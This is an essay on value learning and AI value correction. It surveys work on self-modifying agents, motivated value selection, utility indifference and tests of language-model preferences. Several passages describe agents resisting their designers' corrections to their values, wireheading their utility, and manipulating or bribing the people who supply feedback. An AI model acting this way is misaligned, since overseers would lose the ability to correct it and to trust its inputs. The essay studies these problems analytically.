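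This is an attractive account of how a creature learns what it values, and it supplies a source of evidence other than behaviour, which Armstrong and Mindermann's machine lacks. But the step from facts to values depends on the rule that reward is evidence of value. The brain doesn't deduce that rule from its reward signals. On Wentworth and Lorell's account the rule is built in, and in a robot an engineer would have to write it. The rule also leads to conclusions of the form "I value this". A cruel man's pleasure may be excellent evidence that he values cruelty, but it doesn't follow that he ought to be cruel.

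The is-ought problem is less troubling for someone who thinks that what people ought to do ultimately depends on what they value. On that view, learning what people value largely settles what they ought to do. But the view is itself a bridge premise, linking facts about values to claims about what people ought to do, and philosophers have argued about it for centuries.

### Freezing the values

In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) thinks the is-ought gap is one of three problems that together defeat any attempt to give a powerful AI system a fixed set of values. The other two are that human values conflict in ways no common scale can settle, and that a system changes the world in which its values have to apply. He argues that the known remedies undermine one another. For example, collecting more data about people's choices only records the conflicts between their values in more detail.

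His most distinctive point is about change, and he calls it the extended frame problem. His example is a system trained to get users' consent, which at the time means their explicit approval. Later the system becomes part of their lives, and they approve of things because they have come to trust it. The original training could not have covered whether that still counts as consent. On the ward, the 100 nights of records predate the robot. If the hospital cut its night staff because the robot was there, calling a colleague would no longer mean what it meant to the nurses in those records.

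Spizzirri accepts fixed rules for limited tools that people supervise. For more autonomous systems, he thinks the trap arises when a specification stops changing in response to what it governs, so he favours systems whose values keep developing. He says it is an empirical question whether anyone can build such systems safely.

Spizzirri's use of Hume is less convincing. He observes that someone who picks option A may be expressing a deep commitment, a whim or a misunderstanding, and that the recorded choice looks the same in each case. That is true, but the difficulty is in working out what the person thinks, like the one Armstrong and Mindermann describe. His solution doesn't get from an is to an ought either, because a record of nurses' choices still only describes what they chose, even if the hospital updates it every night. Keeping values open to revision may be wise for other reasons,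 but it requires some standard for telling a good revision from a bad one.

Spizzirri also considers the reply that designers need not derive values from data, because they can assume a framework, such as that each person has a utility function, and use data to fill in the details. He answers that this only moves the gap, because the assumption is "a normative commitment disguised as a modeling choice". This seems half right. The assumption that nurses' preferences fit a utility function is a factual hypothesis, and it may be false if some of their options are on a par. The normative commitment comes when somebody decides that the robot should maximise the function.

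### Supplying the premise openly

Designers could state the commitment openly and defend it. A hospital might announce that its robot ought to follow a patient's known wishes about being woken and, when those wishes are unknown, do what experienced nurses most often do on similar nights. Together with that rule, data about patients' wishes and nurses' practice would validly imply what the robot ought to do. Anyone who disliked the result could see which premise to dispute.

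Research on value learning seldom proceeds this way. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values, chosen from those that cite four influential works in the field. Most of the papers did not define values and instead relied heavily on preferences, such as which of two answers a person likes better. The sample leans towards one research tradition because Smart and colleagues chose the four works themselves. Much of the research in the sample seems to assume, without argument, that machines ought to satisfy preferences.

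A stated premise can itself be challenged. Kim and colleagues concede that "machines ought to have our values" would make the argument valid, but ask what justifies it. Answering with another fact leaves the same gap between is and ought, and answering with another principle invites the same question. People face this regress too. A nurse who defends her decision to wake a patient will also reach a principle for which she has no further argument, but few people would say that she therefore shouldn't make decisions.

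Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, draws a political conclusion from this. He agrees that a machine cannot become ethical just by learning from people's existing choices, since people may be mistaken. Methods that seem to avoid moral questions still require someone to answer them. If a robot is to imitate a virtuous person, somebody has to decide who is virtuous, and if it learns from everyone, somebody has to decide whether that includes sociopaths. Gabriel thinks designers should look for principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection, and for a fair way of choosing them, rather than wait for philosophers to discover the true moral theory. For the ward, this would mean that patients and their families, as well as nurses, had a say in what the robot should do at night.

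## Whether a system that edits its values can correct them

Suppose the hospital discovers that the medicine works just as well at breakfast. A pharmacist raises the health score for waiting from 2 to 8, which brings the total for waiting to 8.5, so the night-care robot lets the patient sleep. This change is a correction because the designer wanted the score to reflect the drug's effect on health, and the old score was too low.

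It is harder to say what would make a change to the weights a correction, because no trial of the drug could show that rest deserves a weight of 0.35 rather than 0.3. A system that edits its own weights therefore needs another standard for judging the new ones. Two obvious candidates are its values before the edit and its values after it.

### Ten nights on the ward

With its original weights, the robot carries out an action that scores 6.4 every night, for a total of 64 over ten nights. If it had access to its own code, it could replace its scoring rule with one that gives every action 10. All three actions would then tie, and if the robot broke ties by choosing the action that used the least battery, it would wait until morning every night. Ten nights of waiting would score 55 under the original weights and 100 under the new rule.

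*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) works out what different agents would do with such an option. In its model, an agent chooses an action at each step and can also choose the utility function it will use from then on. The agent tries to maximise its total future utility. The paper compares three ways of estimating that total, which differ in which utility function the agent uses to score outcomes and whether it foresees how the edit would change its behaviour.

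| Agent | Scores the future by | Expects to act on | Ten nights without the edit | Ten nights with the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Its future values | Either | 64 | 100 |
| Ignorant | Its present values | Its present program | 64 | 64 |
| Realistic | Its present values | Its edited program | 64 | 55 |

The hedonistic agent changes its utility function to one that returns 1 whatever happens. In the paper, utilities run from 0 to 1 and each step counts for a fraction γ of the one before, so this function yields a total of 1 + γ + γ² + …, or 1/(1 − γ), which no other plan can beat. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a chess-playing agent that types its moves into a text interface, finds a bug there, and uses it to set its own utility to 1 forever. Playing well then no longer increases its utility. In the worst case, they say, such an agent would aim only to survive so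 that it could keep receiving its false rewards, and it might be hard to stop.

The ignorant agent is indifferent to the edit because it assumes it will keep choosing as it does now. It might make the edit by accident and lose nine points, a loss it had not predicted.

Everitt and colleagues prove that if the realistic agent starts out choosing optimally, every program it later switches to will also choose optimally by its original utility function, in every situation that actually arises. The agent gives every possible event at least a small probability, so switching to a program that would do worse after some possible event would lower its expected total utility. It therefore refuses to switch, and the same reasoning applies at each later step. The agent may still make harmless edits, such as replacing slow code with faster code that chooses equally well.

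Stephen Omohundro argued earlier that any sufficiently intelligent system will tend to protect its goals. The theorem shows that this depends on the agent foreseeing the effects of an edit and judging them by its present values. A realistic robot won't rewrite its scores, but the proof doesn't rule out that it will hold its sensor against a healthier patient to get a better reading.

### A reform that looks like cheating

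Everitt and colleagues measure performance by the original utility function, so they admit it is "nearly tautological" that realistic agents perform well. If the designers got that function wrong, the agent will resist their attempts to change it.

Suppose the hospital comes to think that it has undervalued patients' rest, and proposes to swap the weights on health and rest. The robot would then wait every night, for a total of 69 by the new weights and 55 by the old. The edit that scored everything 10 also came to 55 by the old weights. A realistic robot refuses both edits because 55 is less than the 64 it gets with no edit. A hedonistic robot would accept the hospital's reform, since 69 is more than 64, but it would prefer the edit that scores everything 10, which gives it 100.

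So neither way of judging distinguishes reform from cheating. The realistic robot counts any change in its behavior as a loss unless the change serves its old weights equally well, while the hedonistic robot favors whichever values are easiest to satisfy.

### Steering what one learns

A robot that learns its values from people can still be hard to correct, because the values it already has can influence what it learns. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes this problem. A robot that asks staff whether to wake patients could get the answer it prefers by asking a nurse at the end of a double shift, or by phrasing the question to favor that answer. A more capable system might bribe the person it asks, or take over the communication channel and send itself the answers.

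Armstrong's example comes from a comedy sketch. An agent gives equal odds to two views of morality, that only cakes are good or that only deaths are. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask someone which view is right. Under its current, divided values, a cake is worth 0.5 and three deaths are worth 1.5. If it asks, it will bake a cake half the time and cause three deaths the other half, which averages 1 by those same values. Causing three deaths without asking is worth 1.5, so it doesn't ask.

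This agent is using its present uncertainty to judge the choices it would make once better informed. It should instead count the cake as worth 1 in the case where it learns that cakes are good, and the deaths as worth 3 in the other case. Asking is then worth 2 on average, so the agent asks. But if it already expects the answer to be "cakes", asking would commit it to a single cake, worth 1, while not asking would leave its odds at fifty-fifty and give it an expected value of 1.5. The agent therefore prefers not to learn the answer.

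To prevent this, Armstrong proposes a condition that he calls "conservation of expected ethics". For any action the agent might take,

expected future probability that a view is correct = present probability that it is correct.

Under this condition, an agent that knows it will hear "cakes" must already believe that cakes are the good option, so it gains nothing by not asking. An agent that thinks both answers equally likely can still learn a great deal by asking, because its current probability of 0.5 is the average of 0 and 1, the probabilities it could hold afterwards. The condition must also hold given any fact. Otherwise the agent could avoid learning, for example, that "the good option is the one that's harder to make", because knowing this would lower what it expects to achieve, even though the fact favours neither cakes nor deaths. Armstrong says it is unclear how to build an agent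 that meets the full condition, which may be too strict to be useful.

An agent that met this condition would still correct its values only in a limited sense. For Armstrong, a moral fact is simply a fact that the agent's program treats as relevant to its morality. If the program treats the nurse's answer that way, the agent will accept it even if the nurse is wrong.

### An agent that doesn't mind being changed

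Armstrong also describes an agent that is indifferent to changes in its values. When a signal tells it to switch from utility function u to utility function v, its score becomes

v − (the v it expects after switching) + (the u it would expect without switching).

For the hospital's reform this gives 69 − 69 + 64 = 64, the same as if the signal had never come, so the robot gains nothing by blocking or provoking the signal. The two adjustments are constants, so they don't affect which action ranks highest, and after the switch the robot pursues the new weights as fully as the old ones.

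The edit that scores everything 10 also totals 64 (100 − 100 + 64). An indifferent robot would therefore accept the cheat as readily as the reform, if each came through the approved channel. Armstrong wants it to resist changes that come any other way, so the quality of its values depends on whoever controls the channel.

He also concedes that indifference can make an agent reckless about the future. If the robot gave rest no weight until tomorrow, it would ruin the whole ward's sleep for a year to save a nurse one minute tonight. It might also neglect the equipment that delivers the signal, or build helpers that don't respond to the signal.

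In *Updating Utility Functions*, Skalse and Shovelain want a system that goes beyond indifference and tries to improve its understanding of what it should pursue. They propose giving it a fixed target that it doesn't yet know. The designer defines a process that would produce a series of utility functions U₁, U₂, U₃ and so on, approaching a limit U∞. The system's goal from the start is to maximise U∞. Their example of such a process is a group of simulated human brains that spend years working out what people want, then pass their best guess and their notes to a fresh group. Nobody has to run this process, because it only specifies the target, and the system can gather evidence about U∞ in any way that works.

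Suppose a hospital committee would set the weight on rest at 0.3 this year, 0.35 next year and then 0.375, halving the step each time and taking the difference from staff time, so that the weight on rest approaches 0.4. With weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, calling a nurse totals 6.7, waking 5.7 and waiting 5.5, so a robot that could foresee the limit would call the nurse tonight. It could also judge edits to its working weights by whether they bring rest closer to 0.4, so raising rest to 0.35 would be a correction and lowering it to 0.25 a mistake.

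But a different committee might go from 0.3 to 0.25 to 0.225, approaching 0.2, and its robot would wake the patient. Both series have limits, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer either committee. One unsolved problem that Skalse and Shovelain list is that somebody must supply the process and be confident that it leads to the right result. A reader commented that this hides the hardest part of the problem inside the process. If the process can ask for new information, such as a survey of patients, the system might also influence the answers and so change its own target.

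### Present values as the judge

Some philosophers would say that there is nothing wrong with a system judging an edit by its present values, since it has no others. C. S. Lewis took the opposite view in *The Abolition of Man*. He imagined a generation with enough power over human nature to decide the values of everyone born afterwards. Its leaders, whom he called the conditioners, can produce a sense of duty in people and must decide whether to keep doing so. Lewis denied that their own sense of duty could guide them, because "Duty itself is up for trial: it cannot also be the judge."

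In an essay on the book, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith replies that it can be both. People offered the chance to love rocks and cruelty instead of joy and beauty can refuse because they don't want the world of rocks and cruelty they would then create. They needn't pretend that anything outside them endorses the refusal. The realistic robot refuses to give every action a 10 in much the same way.

However, a robot built to prefer the most painful option would also refuse to become kind, and its calculation would be just as sound. We can conclude that either robot *ought* to keep its values only if we add the bridge premise that a system ought to have whatever values its present ones favour. That premise is hard to believe in the cruel robot's case.

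It is easier to believe that people can correct their own values, because those values include opinions about their other values. An addict who seeks treatment uses some of his values to change others, and a mother who cares about fairness may decide that she has been favouring one child. The night-care robot has no such opinions, so it can use its present values to reject an edit that would lead to worse nights on the ward, but not to find anything wrong with the values themselves.

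### A rule above the values

The hospital could supply the missing standard by adding a rule, for instance that the robot should adopt whatever weights experienced nurses would agree on after discussing them for a month. The present weights could then be wrong, and an edit would correct them if it brought them closer to what the nurses would agree on. The standard also lies outside the present values in Armstrong's signal and in Skalse and Shovelain's series.

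The bridge premise is now that the robot ought to have the values this rule selects. Somebody wrote the rule, and we can ask whether a month is long enough and why patients have no say. To decide whether the rule itself needs correcting, we would need a further standard, which somebody would also have to write. If the robot could edit its top rule, it would have to judge the edit by the rule it was about to replace.

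Lewis thought that this regress ends in an objective moral law, which he called the Tao, that binds teachers and pupils alike. He compared two Roman fathers who teach their sons that it is noble to die for one's country. One believes it, and Lewis likens him to an old bird teaching a young one to fly. The other only finds it useful for his son to believe it, and treats the boy as a poultry-keeper treats chickens. On Lewis's view, a teacher who doesn't answer to the same law as his pupil can change him but can't correct him.

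Carlsmith objects that Lewis mostly describes how bad things would be without such a law, which is no evidence that it exists. Carlsmith doubts that it does, though he isn't certain. He thinks that people who reject it can still distinguish between offering someone an argument and reprogramming their brain, and can consider whether the person agreed to the process. These distinctions are a good reason to prefer some ways of changing values, but they don't tell us which changes are improvements, because a person can consent to a fair discussion and come out of it with worse values. Even if Lewis was right about the law, an engineer would still need a method for discovering what it requires, and that method would be another rule that somebody had to write.

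### Agreement after reflection

Perhaps the robot could find the right values by thinking, without anyone having to specify them. This would work if reasoners who began with different values tended to reach the same conclusions. In an April 2026 post, Michele Campolo builds on that possibility and describes how a machine might find the right values.

Campolo starts with one of Frankfurt's wantons, an agent that doesn't care which of its desires moves it. Several forces act on the wanton at once, such as reflexes, habits and emotions. Each force is a list of numbers, one for each available action, showing how strongly it pushes towards that action. The wanton takes the action with the largest total across all the forces. The night-care robot already works this way, with its modules' weighted scores as the forces.

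The wanton that interests Campolo has one more force, which is what seems worthwhile to it after it has reasoned. If this force added 1.0 to calling a nurse, the robot would call. The wanton learns to reason because reasoning helps with many tasks, such as finding its way or planning. Eventually its reasoning becomes general enough for it to think about itself. It notices that several forces move it, that one depends on its reasoning, and that this reasoning could be mistaken.

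The wanton then compares ways of acting. Following the most reliable method available seems more worth doing than being moved by unreliable reasoning or by instincts unconnected to what is worth doing. The wanton comes to prefer being moved by this method, so it now cares which force moves it and is no longer a wanton. Campolo predicts that the alternatives will seem less sensible to an agent that has learned to estimate uncertainty, notice relevance and keep thinking when more thought would help, but doesn't claim that they are contradictory.

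None of this determines what the agent will value. Campolo assumes that agents of this kind, given enough knowledge and reasoning, agree that reducing suffering and promoting wellbeing are among the things most worth doing, and refers to earlier posts for the argument. Campolo gives moral philosophers as a partial example, since they begin as babies driven by impulse and some come to live largely by their conclusions. Campolo calls the assumption a best guess and thinks it is worth exploring even without much confidence in it, because it might suggest new ways to build moral machines.

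The account of how a wanton could come to care about its own reasons is plausible. The assumption about suffering is separate, however, and an agent could follow every other step and conclude that its own knowledge, say, most deserves protection. Even if all sufficiently thoughtful agents did come to value wellbeing, it would not follow that the robot ought to value it unless we added a new form of the bridge premise, that systems ought to value what such agents agree on.

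### Where reflection starts

Carlsmith's *An even deeper atheism* examines why Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, expects no such agreement between people and machines. Yudkowsky contrasts goals with beliefs. A false belief about the drug will sooner or later lead to a wrong prediction, and the patient's blood test will show the error. Nothing similar happens to someone with unusual goals, and many different sets of goals remain stable when their owner reflects on them. On this view, Carlsmith says, only coherence and "the contingencies of its starting-point" guide an agent's reflection.

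Coherence rules out very little. A robot with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 ranks its actions consistently, and so does one with weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. Checking either robot's rankings for contradictions would reveal no reason for it to adopt the other's weights.

Carlsmith points out that the same reasoning applies to humans. Classical utilitarians want the greatest balance of happiness over suffering, and negative utilitarians want the least suffering. The two groups often think alike and read the same blogs, yet if each pursued its theory to the limit, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might prefer it empty. Carlsmith quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who compares moral theories to train lines that share a track through the middle of a city and separate further out. Robbing the poor, which everyone condemns, is a case on the shared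 track. Two perfect egoists, Bob and Sally, could also reason identically and still disagree, because each wants things for themselves.

Carlsmith is working out what follows from Yudkowsky's assumptions, but he questions several of them and thinks many people's values would lead to good outcomes. He objects that human convergence is a convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody in that debate had defended. The same could be said of the opposite hypothesis. The utilitarians disagree now, but nobody has tested whether they still would with unlimited time and information.

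### What shared origins do to agreement

Even if reasoners did agree, something other than moral truth might explain their agreement. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, give an example. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learn that somebody gave you a pill designed to produce that belief. The belief may still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. Evolutionary debunking arguments apply the same reasoning to values. According to these arguments, natural selection shaped what people value by favouring values that helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not those values were right.

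Ten people who had taken the baobab pill would agree about baobabs because of the pill. Similarly, if people agree on reflection that suffering is bad, it may be partly because they all inherited an aversion to pain. Machines that learn from human writing would inherit some of that aversion. Campolo expects human biases in the training data to make an agent more likely to conclude that suffering matters. That may well be true, and anyone who wants a kind machine would welcome it, but such biases would make the machine's agreement with us weaker evidence that the conclusion is correct.

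How much correction remains possible depends on how many values the debunking argument covers. A local argument applies only to particular values, so someone who accepts it can give those up while relying on others. For example, Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that evolution undermines egoism but not impartial benevolence, which would help Campolo. A global argument applies to all moral values together, so it leaves none on which to base a correction. Telling the robot to follow the true moral theory, whatever that may be, does not avoid this problem because, as Dale and Saad point out, choosing that criterion is itself a value judgment and falls under the same argument. They consider global arguments the least plausible kind, though, since we may have more reason to doubt an argument that would overturn so many of our beliefs than to doubt the beliefs themselves.

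The philosopher Sharon Street responds to debunking by arguing that moral facts depend on people's attitudes. In a simple version of this view, the moral facts are whatever those attitudes would settle into after a suitable process of reflection. Agreement would then make a moral claim true, and the evolutionary origins of our attitudes would be less of a problem. But creatures that had evolved differently could have different moral facts. For a machine, the bridge premise would lie in the choice of whose attitudes to start from and which process to apply, and that choice is again somebody's higher rule.

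*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues for leaving most high-stakes decisions to AI systems whose priorities change in response to moral arguments, rather than locking in the values people have now. The proposal applies only once the systems are "aligned, coherent, and well-tested", so people would first have to test them against some standard of their own.

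Dale and Saad are warier. They think a machine able to respond to debunking arguments might select the ones that would replace its values with ones that are easier to satisfy. A robot could come to score every action 10 through the arguments it reads, without changing its code. It might also apply the arguments to itself, since it would know that imperfect humans had deliberately shaped its values.

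They therefore suggest that machines should err towards changing their values too little, because people can usually make a missed improvement later, while a single bad change in a powerful system could be disastrous. One way to do this is to have a parliament of AI systems with different outlooks, perhaps a utilitarian, a defender of strict duties and a believer in common sense, which can act only when nearly all of them agree. An argument that misled one member would be less likely to mislead the rest. As a test, they propose showing the members fabricated evidence that evolution explains away our belief that early death is bad, then asking them to vote on killing a hypothetical person in return for a slightly larger budget, with a single vote against being enough to prevent it.

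When its members disagree, the parliament does nothing, which Dale and Saad regard as the safer kind of mistake. On the ward, doing nothing means waiting until morning, so the patient misses the dose.

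## What tests of current AI models show about their values

Anyone can read the night-care robot's values from its table of scores and weights, but a large language model has no such table. Training adjusted the billions of numbers it contains, and nobody typed in how much health should count against sleep. To find out whether it ranks outcomes consistently, researchers have to question it or watch what it does.

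### Choosing between two outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) questioned 23 models, 18 of them open-source. They compiled short descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They gave each model two at a time and required it to answer "A" or "B" to show which it preferred. In most experiments the researchers asked each question ten times, and they presented the options in both orders. Because 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, they concentrated on pairs that seemed nearly tied and that involved outcomes they had seldom tested.

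They then fitted a random utility model to the answers. It treats the utility of an outcome as a number that varies from one answer to the next, around an average μ and with a spread σ. The probability that the language model picks x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the square root is 1, a gap of 0 between the averages gives a probability of 50%, a gap of 0.52 gives 70%, and a gap of 2 gives about 98%. The nurses who woke the patient on 70 nights out of 100 would have a gap of 0.52.

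Mazeika and colleagues tested whether the models' answers were consistent by using the fitted utilities to predict choices they had left out of the fitting. Haphazard answers would be hard to predict this way. Accuracy rose steadily with model size. They also looked for cycles, in which a model chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. Choosing at random would produce cycles in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models produced them in fewer than 1%.

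Besides consistent answers, Mazeika and colleagues found that the more capable models valued a gamble at close to the average utility of its outcomes, as von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions require. When asked open questions, such as which painting from a museum to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. A simple formula could also predict a large model's utilities from its internal activity, so that activity carries information about the ranking. The researchers conclude that value systems have emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense".

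### Ten American lives for one Japanese

Their most disturbing results concern how models trade one good against another. For each good X, the researchers fitted a curve to the utilities of different quantities N:

U(N units of X) = a × ln(N) + b

Mazeika and colleagues found that the choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o implied an exchange rate of roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They inferred such rates by fitting curves to many separate choices, with the utility of N lives given by a ln(N) + b. If a is 1 for both countries, and b is 2.3 for Japan and 0 for the United States, then one Japanese life has a utility of 2.3, and so do ten American lives, because ln(10) is about 2.3. The model's choices also implied a rate of about ten Christian lives for one atheist life, and it ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The model never stated these rates, and Mazeika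 and colleagues say it may deny such preferences when asked directly.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that the question format was responsible. They asked GPT-4o about every pair of the 11 countries in the original analysis, once on a four-point scale with no neutral answer and once on a five-point scale that had one. It favoured some countries over others on the four-point scale but answered "No preference" for every pair on the five-point scale. They conclude that models largely construct such answers in response to how the researcher asks.

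Mazeika and colleagues had already considered how an indifferent model chooses. Offered $3,000 or a car, GPT-4o picked whichever came first. In both orders, it picked $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. Always picking the first option therefore seems to express indifference, and averaging over the two orders counts it as an even split. Across many models, the utilities fitted the choices better after this averaging.

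This explanation answers the objection that order effects make the rankings meaningless, but not the challenge posed by the result with the neutral option. If GPT-4o were indifferent between countries, its forced choices should have split evenly, and they didn't. It may have a bias that it conceals when a more respectable answer is available, or a bias that only breaks ties, as a shopper with no preference between two cans may always reach to the left. The two experiments can't distinguish these explanations. Khan and colleagues also averaged ratings instead of fitting curves, so their forced-choice result reproduces the unequal treatment of countries but doesn't confirm the ten-to-one rate.

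### Changing the wording and the task

A model's ranking is a poor candidate for its values if it depends on details such as punctuation. Mazeika and colleagues translated their questions into other languages, introduced typing errors, relabelled the options and placed the questions in software logs. The rankings given by GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stayed highly correlated across these changes. Khan and colleagues found less consistency when they put 180 opinion-survey questions to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. Reversing the answer scale, or asking for a number instead of words, often moved a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries in the human data.

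Studies of newer models also give mixed results on whether their preferences are stable. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026) had eight models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Nano, choose between films. Rankings from repeated runs had average correlations of at least 0.83, and those of the four large models also stayed similar after rewording. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (Huang and Diggans, 2026) had nine open-weight models generate consumers' preferences and found that each model was self-consistent but that results differed between models. However, *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) reports that instructions phrased as commands seem to make models more likely to choose the first option. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) compared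 30 models on choices between sooner and later rewards. Changing the scenario shifted some models' choices by more than 20 percentage points and hardly affected others.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that adding an option plainly worse than another often changed the odds of a model choosing one of the original two over the other. This is not necessarily irrational, because an orderly rule can have a similar effect. When the night-care robot minimised the largest loss to any module, deleting one option reversed its ranking of the other two.

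*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) changed the model's task, which the tests with typing errors and software logs had left unchanged. Models had to make the choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a script for a video blog. For comparison, they also answered the question on its own. The paper tested Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3-30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model made 122,500 choices among 50 outcomes.

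The overall rankings were similar across tasks, with an average correlation of 0.96, but outcomes as different as a nuclear war and a gift of money keep that correlation high even when the outcomes between them change order. About 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest exchange rate was 2.47 times the smallest, and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 it was 3.68 times. Paraphrasing had much less effect than changing the task. In a companion experiment on countries, changing the task significantly altered Llama 3.3 70B's choices in 22 of 60 comparisons, while paraphrasing did so in 3 of 30.

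These shifts were too systematic to be just noise. But Trhlik and colleagues can't tell whether a model's preferences changed with the task or only its writing did, to suit the likely readers of that kind of text. A ghostwriter's drafts for a newspaper and for a video blogger would also differ, even if the ghostwriter's opinions stayed the same.

### Contradictions in newer models

Philosophers sometimes object that fitting a utility function to a fixed set of choices is too easy. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, asked whether a model's preferences extend to new cases. For example, a model that chooses giving a patient four hours of unbroken sleep over saving a nurse ten minutes should also choose six hours over the ten minutes.

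They had Claude Opus 4.6 write seven better and seven worse versions of each of 100 outcomes from the original set. They compared every version with 30 other outcomes, 20 times each. A model passes on a given outcome and comparison if the better versions never win less often than the worse ones. The table gives pass rates for the models they tested both with and without "reasoning", a setting in which the model works through a problem before it answers.

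| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Super 120B | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

When the researchers asked GPT-5.4 to compare two versions directly, it put them in the expected order 99% of the time. So in the failures, the model contradicts its own ranking when an unrelated outcome enters the comparison, rather than disagreeing about which version is better. The results also count against the claim that consistency simply grows with model size, since GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full GPT-5.4. Reasoning helped most of these models but made GLM-4.5 worse.

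The test counts a single small dip in win rate across the seven versions as a failure, even though most of the curves followed a clear trend. But a model that rejects all seven versions every time still passes, because its win rate never falls. Opus 4.6 had notably flat curves on average, so its leading score may partly reflect indifference to the improvements.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, looked for the source of contradictions in the preferences of seven open-weight models. One of their tasks came from the Moral Machine, an experiment in which a runaway car must hit one of two people. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete. A single ranking with random noise couldn't explain the pattern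 of contradictions, and the contradictions remained when the researchers held wording and order fixed.

They propose that the model has several rankings, each internally consistent, and uses one or another when it answers. Combining such rankings can produce a cycle, as happened with the three modules competing under W-learning. On the Moral Machine task, DeepSeek-R1 14B's answers resembled a mixture of about 4.9 rankings, while a single ranking was enough to account for Gemma 4 31B's answers.

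The different rankings in the moral dilemmas may not be separate sets of values, although Chawla and colleagues speak of a "parliament of thoughts". When they asked which of two American cities had more people, OLMo 3 7B again needed about 4.9 rankings, even though those questions have only one correct order. A conflict of values didn't cause the model's inconsistency about cities, and whatever did may also cause its inconsistency in the moral dilemmas.

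### Whether a model works for what it prefers

People often try harder when something they want depends on the result. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether the same is true of DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus. They first repeated Mazeika and colleagues' method on these newer models. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices held back from the fitting, so the newer models' forced choices are orderly too.

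Next they had each model write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations. The instructions said that if the piece won a competition, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Other language models compared the pieces without knowing which outcome each one supported. Pieces written for the high-ranked outcome won 51.2% of the decided comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. Simply urging the model to do well raised the figure to 76.8%, so the judges could recognise better work.

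This weakens the inference from an orderly ranking to a motive. It doesn't show that the models have no motives, because a conscientious translator may do equally good work no matter who benefits. The models also did worse when winning would fund something generally harmful: their work won only 40.5% of comparisons with work that had no stated consequence. Zhou and Ackerman also cite a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues, which found that models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and which requests they refused, but the results for task performance were mixed or null.

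### Changing what an action does

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents roughly as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. A rock may be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider, so blocking the pipe isn't its goal. A test based on this definition can be run without asking a system about its preferences.

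The paper's main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so going right finds it with a probability of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left with a probability of 0.3. The experimenter then changes the odds, so that the cheese is on the right only 10% of the time, and lets the mouse learn this. Going left now finds the cheese with a probability of 0.7. If the mouse switches to going left, it was going right because of the cheese, but if it keeps going right, its earlier success was luck.

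To make this precise, Kenton and colleagues add a second layer to an ordinary causal diagram. The ordinary variables are what the mouse does, where it ends up and whether it eats. Each has a *mechanism* variable that determines how it depends on the others, such as the slipperiness of the ice, the chance that the cheese is on the right, or the mouse's rule for choosing. If changing the chance that the cheese is on the right changes the mouse's rule, the diagram gets an arrow from the first to the second. An algorithm uses these arrows to identify which variables are decisions and which are the goals those decisions serve.

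An ordinary thermostat fails the test because it would keep switching the heater on in the cold even if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with the process that created it counts as an agent. Kenton and colleagues similarly say that in reinforcement learning, the training process adapts to what actions do, but the finished program generally doesn't once it is frozen.

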